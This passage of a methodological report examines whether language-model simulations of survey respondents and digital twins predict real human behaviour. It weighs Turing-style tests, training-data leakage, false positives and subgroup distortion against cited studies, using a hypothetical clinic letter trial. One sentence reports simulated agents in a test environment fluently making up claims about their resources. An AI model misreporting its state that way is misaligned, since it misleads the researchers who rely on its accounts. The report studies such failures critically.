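*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) used software instead of human judges. Nine openly available models wrote one-sentence replies to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit, each imitating a particular user or, on Bluesky, a group of similar users. A classifier then learned to tell these replies from human ones, so 50 per cent accuracy would mean a perfect imitation. A second program measured how close each reply was in meaning to the user's real reply, on a scale where identical meanings score 1.

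With persona prompts alone, the classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time for every model. Describing the user's interests and style barely helped, and sometimes made the replies easier to spot. Adding ten of the user's earlier replies and some relevant earlier posts helped more. Models without assistant tuning were harder to detect than tuned ones, which supports the idea that tuning itself makes text easier to detect. Even after these improvements, the classifier detected the models' replies with 70 to 80 per cent accuracy, largely from emotional tone and word length.

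Pagan and colleagues had each model write 20 candidate replies to every message. They picked the reply that looked most human in style and, separately, the one closest in meaning to the user's real reply. The two methods picked the same reply for 5 to 10 per cent of messages, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance. On Bluesky, the median similarity in meaning to the real reply was 0.32 for replies chosen by style and 0.51 for those chosen by meaning. The medians were 0.17 and 0.32 on X, and 0.19 and 0.36 on Reddit.

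They describe this as a trade-off between sounding human and meaning what people mean. Part of the gap comes from the method, since choosing whichever of 20 replies is most similar to the user's real one is bound to raise similarity. That choice also requires the real reply, which a researcher who needs a simulation doesn't have. A fairer comparison is with the models' replies to a persona prompt before any selection, which scored 0.36, 0.19 and 0.25. Choosing by style lowered these scores by 0.02 to 0.06, so the more human-sounding replies were slightly less accurate.

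The results may not carry over to larger models. Eight of the nine models tested had between four and eight billion weights, and most commercial assistants are far bigger. The ninth, with 70 billion, did no better, but a single model is weak evidence about the effect of size. Similarity to one real reply is also a rough measure, because the same user might have answered differently an hour later.

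Choosing the best of several prompts also weakens a reader test as evidence. Suppose an unfaithful simulation passes the test only 10 per cent of the time, as in the older case above, and the clinics try 20 versions of the prompt and keep the one that reads best. If the versions succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. A faithful simulation would almost certainly produce a pass too, so the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 1.1 without any improvement in the model.

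### Conversations that run too smoothly

A simulation can also read better because it leaves out a difficulty of real conversations, where people have to find out what the other person wants. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of simulating a conversation. In one, a single model receives both characters' private goals and writes the whole dialogue. In the other, two copies of the model each play one character, and neither has the other's private information. Only the second arrangement resembles a meeting between real people in this respect.

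Zhou and colleagues used scenarios such as haggling over a second-hand chair, or two strangers at a party working out whether they have a friend in common. They ran 450 simulations of each kind with GPT-3.5 and the same number with Mixtral. Human raters found the scripted conversations clearly more natural than those between separate agents, which were wordy and repetitive.

The scripts were natural partly because they skipped the hard part of each task. In the party scenario, a scripted character would ask whether the other knew a certain person, and that person would be the mutual friend. On average, the friend's name came up 13 per cent of the way through a script and 39 per cent of the way through a conversation between separate agents. In the haggling scenario, 94 per cent of the scripts ended in a sale, compared with 30 per cent of the conversations between agents.

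After further training on 1,252 scripts, GPT-3.5 played the characters separately. Raters found its conversations as natural as the scripts. Its sales rate rose to 93 per cent, apparently because it had learned to agree. It barely improved when the characters had to find a mutual friend, because the scripts' method of asking about the right person at once works only for a writer who has seen both lists of friends. The training taught the model the style of the scripts but very little of the skill needed to play the characters separately.

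The models are old, and newer ones would probably be less wordy. Zhou and colleagues also did not report how often real people reach a deal in these scenarios, so the 30 per cent may be no closer to the real rate than the 94. Their experiment does show that raters preferred the arrangement that was less like the real situation. They also found, by reading the code, that an early version of the 2023 virtual town described at the start of this report had generated its conversations as scripts, although the published paper did not mention this.

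The clinics could run into the same problem. If one model wrote a whole telephone call between a receptionist and a reluctant patient, its prompt would include the patient's private reason for staying away. Real receptionists have to guess that reason, but the simulated one could address it in the first minute, and the call would sound natural and end in a booking.

### The fluency fallacy

In these cases, readers treat a convincing text as a sign of something they have not observed. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues call this the fluency fallacy in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2026), a review of simulations in which many language-model characters interact. They define it as evaluators' failure to tell a simulation's valid decisions from its invalid ones when a fluent explanation accompanies both. They connect it to the well-known psychological finding that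 people tend to judge a statement true when it is easy to process.

They propose a way to measure it. Evaluators rate how plausible each simulated decision seems, and the researchers check separately whether it was valid, for example whether a character who bought something had the money. The index is

FF = 1 − AUC,

where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid decision has a higher plausibility rating than a randomly chosen invalid one. Suppose three valid decisions have ratings of 8, 7 and 5, and three invalid ones have ratings of 9, 6 and 4. In the nine possible pairs, the valid decision has the higher rating five times, so AUC is 0.56 and FF is 0.44. At an FF of 0.5 the evaluators do no better than chance, and above that the more plausible decisions are more often the wrong ones.

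The index applies the logic of the likelihood ratio to a scale of ratings instead of a pass or fail. If valid and invalid decisions receive the same spread of ratings, every rating has a likelihood ratio of 1 and AUC is 0.5. Taillandier and colleagues propose the index but have not yet measured it. Measuring it for many simulations of known accuracy would be the most direct test of this section's argument, because the Turing tests above show how often machines pass but not whether the faithful ones pass more often.

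They expect the fallacy to be worst where feedback is slow, conversations are long, and nothing in the simulation enforces physical or financial limits. They also suspect that people who know the subject but not the modelling are especially vulnerable, because they focus on whether the characters seem realistic. The clinics' nurses would fit that description.

Their main remedy is to remove the prose before judging, so that evaluators look only at what the simulated characters did, such as how they spent money or time or how they voted. The simulation should also keep its own records instead of relying on what the characters claim. Taillandier and colleagues cite a test environment called Emergence World, in which characters kept up a plausible conversation while making up claims about the resources they had. In the clinics' case, this remedy would mean hiding the widower's explanation and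 keeping only his choice of letter. With only the 1,000 choices to look at, the staff would probably ask sooner whether anyone had compared them with real ones.

### Whether passing is at least necessary

An advocate of simulating people with language models can accept that passing for human proves little and still see it as a minimum requirement. A perfect simulation of a person would write as that person does, so if readers can spot the simulation, something in it must be wrong. On this view, a reader test at least removes bad simulations.

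Checking a minimum requirement is useful only if some candidates fail it. Even if faithful simulations always passed for human, and unfaithful ones did so 85 per cent of the time, passing would have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.85, or about 1.18. That would raise the clinics' confidence that a simulation is faithful from 30 to about 34 per cent.

Passing for human is also unnecessary for most purposes. Many simulated surveys return only the number of an answer, so there is no prose to judge. Suppose the clinics' simulated patients all wrote in stiff paragraphs with perfect punctuation, and every reader could immediately tell they were simulated. If the simulation predicted 30 per cent uptake for letter A and 33 per cent for letter B, and a trial then found the same, the clinics should trust it more than one whose patients sounded human but whose percentages were wrong.

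On the Strange Stories test, human and GPT-5 answers differed in style but agreed in content. Every answer the judges compared had full marks, yet GPT-5 could still usually tell the human answers from its own. Rejecting the model for its punctuation would mean rejecting it for something the test does not measure.

Some failures to pass for human do matter. If a simulated patient breaks off to explain that it is an AI, the reply is no longer an answer from that patient's point of view, and the clinics should discard it. Style also matters when the researcher needs the text itself. A company that tests a customer-service agent on simulated customers has reason to care how they write, because an agent that copes with tidy messages may fail with muddled ones. Taillandier and colleagues rate games and training exercises as the most suitable use of language-model characters, because a plausible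 story is most of what the participants need. In such cases a reader test measures something close to the purpose of the simulation, although a judge's general impression is a crude measure of whether simulated customers are muddled in the ways real customers are.

The strictest version of the advocate's reply appeals to what Zhao and colleagues call absent information. If simulated and human replies had the same distribution for every letter and every kind of patient, no reader or program could tell them apart, and the simulated share choosing letter B would equal the real one. But reading replies one at a time cannot establish such a complete behavioural match. Suppose real patients, shown both letters, would split evenly between them. Each of the clinics' 1,000 simulated replies could still be exactly what some real patient would have written, and a reader who compared them with real replies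 in pairs would find nothing wrong, even though the simulation contained 220 too many patients who prefer letter B.

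## Does matching published results show more than memory?

The clinics' staff cannot tell from reading 1,000 convincing replies whether too many of the replies favour letter B. To find out, they need a human result to compare with the simulated one, and journals contain thousands that are free to use. Most researchers who test simulated participants therefore repeat published experiments with them and count how often the findings agree. But the model's training text probably includes the journals too, so a model may reproduce a finding only because it was trained on the article.

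Suppose the clinics simulate a published trial of two other reminder letters and get the published result. Suppose also that a model able to predict patients' behaviour would match that result 80 per cent of the time, and a model without that ability would match it 25 per cent of the time by luck. The match then has a likelihood ratio of 3.2 and raises the clinics' confidence that their model can predict patients' behaviour from 30 to 58 per cent. Now suppose that either model, if trained on the article, would reproduce the result from memory three times in four and otherwise do as well as before. The model that can predict behaviour would then match the result 95 per cent of the time, and the other 81 per cent. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.17, and a match raises the clinics' confidence from 30 to only 33 per cent.

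A model can reasonably learn from earlier studies. If it uses 200 old trials to forecast the effect of a new reminder letter, it is drawing on past results, as a nurse draws on experience. The problem arises only when researchers score the model on trials it could have memorised.

Outsiders can seldom check for leakage directly because most companies disclose only a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Hullman and colleagues found that researchers rarely try to check. Of the 53 studies Anthis and colleagues reviewed, only one compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with people's predictions of the same results.

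### Experiments that GPT-4 could not have read about

Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and two colleagues carried out that one study, circulated it in 2024 and published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. It is the strongest evidence that models can predict people's behaviour rather than just remember it.

They collected 70 survey experiments, in which researchers had randomly assigned respondents to read different messages and then compared their answers. The experiments came from Time-Sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences, a programme that recruits nationally representative samples of Americans. All 70 were preregistered, meaning the researchers had recorded their plans before collecting data. Together they had 119,330 participants and yielded 469 treatment effects.

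Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical respondent, one of the messages and the survey question, and asked it to estimate the respondent's answer. They repeated this for a representative set of respondents under each condition and took the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect. Across the archive, the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, about as high as that of human forecasters' pooled guesses.

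To separate prediction from memory, the researchers looked at experiments whose results nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff. The correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the actual results was similarly high for these experiments, whereas it should have dropped sharply if GPT-4 had been recalling results. GPT-4 could still draw on related research and guess what the experimenters expected to find, but human forecasters do the same, and neither means that the results leaked into its training data.

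The predictions were much less accurate about the size of effects. In a commentary on the study, the economist Steve Bickley notes that the predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones. This error does not lower the correlation. If three messages have true effects of 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is still a perfect 1.

The error would lead the clinics to run too small a trial. If letter B really raises uptake by 3 percentage points, a simulation with the same bias would predict about 6. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 36 per cent, the clinics would recruit about 1,900 patients, but a 3-point effect requires about 7,500. Their trial would have roughly a 3 in 10 chance of detecting the real effect, and they might well conclude that letter B did nothing.

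Hewitt and colleagues also collected 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many treatments at once against the same outcome. The correlations were lower for these studies, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. The clinics' choice between letters resembles a small megastudy. According to Anthis and colleagues, correlations were also low for field experiments, which measure behaviour in everyday settings, and for differences in effect between demographic groups. Testing whether a mailed letter leads to a clinic visit would be a field experiment. GPT-4's record on survey experiments therefore supports only modest confidence about the flu letters.

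Bickley reports that GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone. The model and the people must therefore have made partly different mistakes. The clinics could average a simulation's predictions with their nurses' guesses at almost no cost.

Other forecasting studies found partly similar results. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested how well two models could forecast the findings of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the previous generation. The gap between the two models shows how quickly conclusions about models can become outdated, although a single experiment measures that gap only roughly.

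Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report a more favourable result. Their system predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78 per cent accuracy. But they took the experiments from well-known economics articles, the kind of text a model is likely to have been trained on. Their measure also differs from a correlation, since a model can often choose the right outcome and still misjudge the size of the effect. Their result therefore doesn't overturn the low correlations that Hewitt and colleagues found.

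GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well predict better. Running them on the same archive cannot confirm this, because results that were unpublished when GPT-4's training ended have since come out and may be in the newer models' training data. A clean test of a 2026 model needs experiments from after its training cutoff.

### Studies that found nothing

A model that understands people should predict when a treatment will have no effect as well as when it will have one. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) ran the largest test of this so far in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* They repeated 156 experiments from five psychology and management journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. In each experiment, participants read about an invented situation, such as a conflict at work, and said how they would respond.

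Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects, meaning they found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the human study. They reproduced 46 to 63 per cent of the interaction effects, where one factor changes the influence of another. But in 68 to 83 per cent of the cases where the human study had found no significant effect, the models found one.

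The two best-known figures, 81 and 83 per cent, are each the top of a range across three models, and they may not come from the same model. Dividing them gives a likelihood ratio of 0.98, which would mean that a significant simulated result provides almost no evidence. But the ratio could be anywhere from 0.88 to 1.19, depending on which ends of the ranges are paired.

An earlier version of the study used only GPT-4, so both figures come from the same model. GPT-4 reproduced 75.4 per cent of main effects and found significant effects in 71.6 per cent of the cases where people had shown none. Dividing these gives 1.05, but the first percentage includes only effects in the right direction, while the second includes effects in either direction.

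A fairer comparison ignores direction in both cases. Cui and colleagues report that 76.67 per cent of the human results and 86.49 per cent of GPT-4's were significant. If these figures cover the same effects as the 71.6 per cent, the results per 1,000 effects would be as follows.

| | Significant in people | Not significant in people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant with GPT-4 | 698 | 167 | 865 |
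| Not significant with GPT-4 | 69 | 66 | 135 |
| Total | 767 | 233 | 1,000 |

Simulations with GPT-4 produced a significant effect in 91 per cent of the cases where people showed one (698 of 767) and in 72 per cent of the cases where they did not, a likelihood ratio of 1.27. If the clinics thought there was a 30 per cent chance that their two letters really differed in effect, a significant simulated difference would raise it to 35 per cent. The simulations matched the human results for 764 of the 1,000 effects. Predicting that every effect would be significant, without any simulation, would have matched 767.

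The clinics also want to know which letter is better. If the model's false alarms are equally likely to favour either letter, only half of them favour B, and the ratio for a significant result in favour of B is 75.4 / 35.8, or about 2.1. If all the false alarms favour the letter the experimenters expected to do better, the ratio is 1.05. The true figure is probably between the two, so a significant simulated result is weak to modest evidence.

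The false alarms arise largely because simulated participants vary too little. Suppose 100 patients read each letter, and letter B produces an average rating of intention to get vaccinated that is 0.2 points higher on a 10-point scale. If the standard deviation is 2, as it might be among people, the difference is 0.7 times its standard error, which is not significant. If simulated patients have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same difference is 2.8 times its standard error, which is significant. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4's confidence intervals were narrower than the human ones for 484 of 499 effects.

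Li Ning, who led the research, interprets the false alarms more favourably. In Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, he suggests that people get distracted and give noisy answers, so a human experiment can miss an effect that a simulation detects. Some of the human null results must have missed real effects, since many experiments are too small to detect weak ones. But a simulation that finds an effect nearly everywhere cannot show which null results those are.

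Effect sizes contain more information than significance. Cui and colleagues ranked 499 effects by size in the human studies and again in GPT-4's, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.457. They consider this comparable to the results of earlier projects that repeated experiments with new human participants. GPT-4's effects were about 1.4 times as large as the human ones on average, and the human effect fell inside GPT-4's 95 per cent confidence interval only 19 per cent of the time.

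GPT-4's errors also suggest that it was responding to the scenarios rather than simply reciting published results. The 156 experiments appeared in leading journals over the previous decade, so much of that research was probably in the training text. A model that simply recited the articles would have reproduced their null results too, but GPT-4 mostly did not. It seems to have tended to treat any difference between scenarios as important. This evidence is not conclusive, because articles give their null results less prominence and a model may remember them less well.

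The models did poorly on sensitive subjects even though published results may have leaked into their training data. Hullman and colleagues report that the share of main effects reproduced fell from 77 to 42 per cent for studies of topics such as race and gender. Articles on race are no less public than others, so a lack of training text is unlikely to explain the drop. Li's team found that the models tended to choose the ethically safe answer even when instructed to ignore social norms, and attributed this to developers' safeguards. Chen and colleagues found that ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas made field experiments hard to predict.

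### Findings that were never true

Published findings that fail when other researchers repeat the experiment offer another way to separate memory from prediction. A model that represents people well should reproduce only the true findings, while one that draws on the original articles should reproduce false findings just as readily.

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, tested GPT-3.5 on studies from Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments. Of the eight studies they could analyse, GPT-3.5 reproduced the original result in three and matched the Many Labs 2 result in three. Eight studies are too few to tell which set of results it resembled more.

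Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*. They simulated 14 studies and checked whether the simulated effects supported the original findings. Nine of the studies had held up when researchers repeated them with new participants, and five had not. The best of the four models reached an F1 score of 77 per cent. This score combines the share of relevant cases a method finds with the share of its picks that are correct. If the relevant cases are the studies that held up, labelling all 14 as sound would score 78 per cent. So this result does not yet show that simulations can distinguish sound findings from unsound ones.

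### Experiments that a model can recognise

Researchers can also change details that should make little difference to people and see whether the model's answers stay the same. Aher and colleagues did this by writing new versions of the classic experiments they used. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu made a much smaller change, reversing the order of the answer options. GPT-3.5 identified as politically conservative in 99.6 per cent of cases with the original order and as liberal in 99.3 per cent with the reversed order. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but a researcher who tried only one order would not have detected the problem.

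Models can fail to match human results even on a famous experiment, as they do in the number game described earlier, where they nearly always choose 19 or 20. The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published the game in 2012 to measure how many steps ahead people think. A player who ignores the opponent asks for 20 points. A player who expects the opponent to do this asks for 19 and, if right, gets 39. Someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. The human median of 17 corresponds to three steps, while the models' usual answers correspond to none or one.

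Gao and colleagues, in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024), tested many models on a game, along with several more advanced methods for making the models' choices resemble people's. Nearly all failed to reproduce the spread of human choices, for reasons that varied unpredictably and included the language of the prompt, the role assigned to the model and the developers' safeguards. The human results had been in print for more than a decade, so having a study in the training text does not guarantee a match either, even if the model can describe what people did.

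Knowledge of an experiment can also distort a simulation without supplying its results. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, audited 42 papers that simulate groups of interacting people. The name stands for six requirements:

- Profile: the characters differ from one another.
- Interaction: they respond to each other's actions, not to a summary supplied by the researcher.
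- Memory: they retain what has happened to them.
- Minimal control: the prompt does not dictate the outcome.
- Unawareness: the characters cannot infer the hypothesis.
- Realism: researchers compare the results with data on real people, not with an idealised theory.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues could evaluate 34 of the papers, and 31 of these broke at least one requirement. To check whether models were unaware of a study's purpose, they gave five leading models the instructions from each paper and asked them to infer what the simulation was about. The models were right in 47.6 per cent of cases. Psychologists often disguise the purpose of a study because people may act as they think the experimenter wants, but this is harder to do with a model whose training text includes psychology textbooks.

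Prompts that dictated the outcome were even more common, at 65.3 per cent. In one paper on how false news spreads, the researchers told the characters to "demonstrate confirmation bias", the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. If the characters then keep their beliefs, this shows only that the model follows instructions.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues repeated five of the experiments under stricter conditions, including the telephone game, in which a message changes as people pass it along a chain. The reported group behaviour often disappeared or reversed. Their criticism applies most strongly to simulations of whole groups. The clinics' simulation is simpler, but a model could easily infer the expected answer if the prompt mentioned a study of whether booked appointments raise uptake.

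### After the training text ends

Researchers can also test for recall by comparing models whose training text ended before and after a study was published. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* does this for a survey of 125 countries, using models from the same developer, such as a Claude model whose training text ended in August 2023 and one whose text ended in July 2024. If the models were recalling the survey, their errors should shrink once their training text could include it. A smaller error in the later model is ambiguous because newer models are usually better, but good accuracy in the earlier model is harder to attribute to recall.

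Sometimes the model makes its predictions before any human answers exist. In August 2026, TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* reported on research in which GPT-4 forecast personality scores months before anyone answered the questions. GPT-4 had also invented personality traits from the manual for a Bosch oven. It predicted the overall patterns in people's answers, which supports Hewitt and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4 can forecast results it has never seen.

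The results for opinion polls are less encouraging. Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the failure of simulated ones, has published several comparisons. In the first, *Synthetic Sampling Report*, Morris (2025) found average errors of 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model, and larger errors on questions that went beyond the training data. According to *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, simulated samples were about 4 points off on Donald Trump's approval rating but predicted attitudes badly on less common questions.

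A model would produce this pattern if it relied on remembered polls, but also if it relied on party stereotypes, since a respondent's party nearly determines whether they approve of Trump. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared 18 models with a large US election survey and found reasons to doubt how the models reached their answers. Accuracy varied widely between models, and small changes in a prompt's wording could alter the results severely.

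A newer model and a longer prompt do not guarantee a better estimate. Verasight's *December Client Research Highlights* reports that, for Trump's approval, GPT-5 with the most background information was the least accurate combination of model and prompt the company tried. This result covers one question, which the company chose.

No model can have memorised the result of an election that has not yet happened. *AI polls are fake polls* reports that one seller of simulated polls predicted in 2024 that no traditional poll would exist by the next general election, but the article's author was still collecting polls every day about seven months before the 2026 midterms. Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 simulation made its largest error, 6 points, on the 2020 election, the only one of its three elections held after the training text ended. Even an accurate forecast would be ambiguous, because a model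 that has learned how each state usually votes could come close without predicting anything new.

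## Does matching the average answer mean matching the population?

Simulated polls came within about 4 points of Donald Trump's approval rating, but that is a single figure. The clinics also want to know how much patients differ from one another, which groups are less likely to come, and which attitudes tend to go together in the same person. A simulation can reproduce an average and still get all of this wrong.

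### Eight patients

Suppose the clinics ask eight real patients to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely they are to get vaccinated and how much they trust their doctor's advice. Patients 1 to 4 have had a flu vaccine before, and patients 5 to 8 have not. The clinics then build a digital twin of each patient and ask the twins the same questions.

| Patient | Earlier vaccine | Patient's intention | Patient's trust | Twin's intention | Twin's trust |
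|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 10 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | Yes | 8 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | Yes | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | Yes | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | No | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | No | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | No | 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | No | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Average intention and average trust are both 6 among the patients and among the twins, so the simulation would look perfect to anyone who compared only the averages.

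The twins' ratings vary less than the patients', with a standard deviation of 2.1 for intention instead of 2.7. If the nurses plan to phone everyone who gives a rating of 3 or lower, the simulation would lead them to expect one call for every eight patients, but they will have to make two.

The gap between the groups is also too wide among the twins. Patients who have had the vaccine before average 7 and the others 5, while their twins average 8 and 4. The clinics might therefore aim their reminders at people who have never had the vaccine and overlook patient 4, who has had it but will probably not come this winter. The twins vary less overall, even though their groups are further apart, because the twins within each group are nearly identical. Earlier vaccination accounts for 14 per cent of the variance in intention among the patients and 89 per cent among the twins.

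The twins' answers are also too strongly correlated with each other. The correlation between intention and trust is 0.25 among the patients and 0.79 among the twins. Clinics relying on the twins might spend their budget on building trust, but patient 7 trusts the doctor and still doesn't expect to come, perhaps because they have no lift to the clinic. Errors like these also distort regressions, as happened with the model that exaggerated the effect of habit.

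### Groups that differ too much or too little

For a Pew Research Center study published in September 2026, Smith and five colleagues built digital twins from profile information and compared the twins' answers with the results of high-quality polls. The twins' errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults. The twins also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal (Smith 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

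One simple mechanism could produce both results. Suppose 65 per cent of Republicans and 45 per cent of Democrats support some policy, and each twin gives the most common answer in its party. Every Republican twin then supports the policy and every Democratic twin opposes it, so the gap between the parties grows from 20 points to 100. With equal numbers in each party, overall support falls only from 55 to 50 per cent. If Democratic support is 55 per cent instead, every twin supports the policy and the gap disappears. Real models are less extreme, but GPT-4o came close in the test by Jang and colleagues, often giving the same answer in all 50 runs.

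Pew has an interest in this debate because it surveys people. Its vice-president for methods, Courtney Kennedy, had said in May that Pew does not use AI to simulate public opinion, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). Verasight, which has a similar interest, also found large subgroup errors, averaging 10 points and reaching 30 for the smallest subgroups, in samples whose overall figures on familiar political questions were nearly right (*Synthetic Sampling Report IV*).

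Some of that error may come from the human survey. A subgroup of 50 real respondents has a margin of error of about 14 points, so even a perfect simulation would often differ from the survey result by several points. A fairer test compares the model with a simple alternative on the same human data, so that survey noise affects both scores.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models against ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, using persona prompts for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than a baseline that ignored group differences and assigned every group the survey's overall average.

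A model can do worse than the average even if it knows which group is higher. Suppose 29 per cent of men and 31 per cent of women come for their vaccination. Assigning both groups the average of 30 gives an error of 1 point for each. A model that predicts 25 and 35 per cent has the right average and the right direction, but it is wrong by 4 points for each group. In general, if d is a group's true distance from the average and the model has the average right, its prediction d̂ is more accurate than the average only when

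0 < d̂/d < 2.

A model therefore has to get the direction of the difference between groups right without more than doubling its size. These differences are small on many questions, so a model can easily double them.

Ratto found that the models understated group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and rarely showed the largest differences between the right groups. The models were less accurate for people with less education, low incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Sometimes two models misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so the clinics could not use the same correction for every model.

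His results on particular questions are more worrying for the clinics. The models erased differences between groups in reports of everyday experiences such as access to services. A booked slot may not help patients who can't get to an appointment, and a simulation with this fault would make those patients look like everyone else.

Even when a simulated group's answers differ from other groups' answers, they may resemble an outsider's imitation, as Lin noted. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson made this case in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, arguing that models used in place of participants misportray and flatten identity groups. Persona prompts may encourage this, because people seldom announce their identity when they write about something else. A Bengali-speaking pensioner complaining about a bus timetable has no reason to mention her first language, but a journalist writing about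 Bengali-speaking pensioners mentions it in the first line. A prompt that names the group may therefore lead the model to write like the journalist. The simulated pensioner would then talk about language barriers and family instead of the timetable.

A model's picture of public opinion can also be out of date, and Pew's researchers examined timely and topical questions separately. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports four experiments for Verasight. A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was wrong by as much as 12.8 points, and giving the models live news did not help.

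### Two verdicts on digital twins

Digital twins should be less prone to these faults than simulated participants built from a few demographic facts, but researchers have reached very different conclusions about them.

The favourable evidence comes from Park and colleagues' interviews with 1,052 Americans. In the first version of their paper (2024), the simulated twins matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. People's consistency with their own earlier answers is the test-retest ceiling, the most a simulation can be expected to reach. The revised paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports higher figures, which the following table compares with simpler methods. The last column divides each method's accuracy by the ceiling.

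| Method | Answers matching the person's | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin given demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone already reaches 75 per cent of the ceiling, although it treats all 1,052 people as identical. A figure like 85 per cent is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The best twin in the table covers about two thirds of the distance from that baseline to the ceiling, which is still substantial. The twin given only demographic facts covers about a twentieth.

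Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reach the unfavourable verdict in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built their twins from the Twin-2K-500 dataset. In an earlier test on questions held out from that dataset, the twins had reached 88 per cent of the ceiling. Peng and colleagues invited people from the dataset to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms and luxury goods, and gave the same studies to the twins.

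Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and those of their language-model twins averaged only 0.20. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, so it was about as accurate as an average from eight to ten real people. On individual answers, the twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match. Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.746, the same model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

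Twins can reach a high share of the ceiling and still correlate weakly with patients' answers. Suppose 80 of 100 patients would keep an appointment and 20 would not, and patients repeat their own answers 90 per cent of the time. The twins answer as follows.

| | Patient says yes | Patient says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin says yes | 74 | 16 | 90 |
| Twin says no | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

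The twins are right about 78 patients, or 87 per cent of the ceiling, but the correlation between patients' and twins' answers is 0.17. Nurses who telephoned the 10 patients whose twins said no would reach only 4 of the 20 patients who would say no themselves. If every twin said yes, accuracy would rise to 80 patients, or 89 per cent of the ceiling, but the twins' answers would contain no information about who would say no.

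Correlation can also be high when accuracy is not. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. If both twins answer 3, each is wrong by one point. If they answer 3 and 5, each is still wrong by one point, but they now put the two people in the right order. Such twins could help the clinics decide whom to call first, but not predict how many patients will come.

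The way researchers calculate a correlation also matters. Peng and colleagues point out that the 2024 version of Park's study calculated it across questions for each person. Almost everyone strongly agrees that they want to be healthy and disagrees that they enjoy waiting rooms, so a twin of the wrong person would also score well. Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question, which tests whether twins capture the differences between people.

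The tasks also differed. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one General Social Survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a man who says he is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A personality test gives a model much less information for predicting whether someone will share a particular news article.

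Peng's twins may therefore be weak partly because of the personal data they were given, rather than the language model. To check, the researchers used the same data to train an ordinary statistical program on other people's answers to each new question. Even after training on 650 people, its correlation with people's answers stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen no one's answers to the new question, did as well as the program did after training on about 180 people. That is an advantage when nobody has answered the question yet. But by the earlier formula, at a correlation of 0.20, adding twins to the clinics' 200 human answers gives only as much information as about 208 human answers.

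### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins misrepresented people:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.
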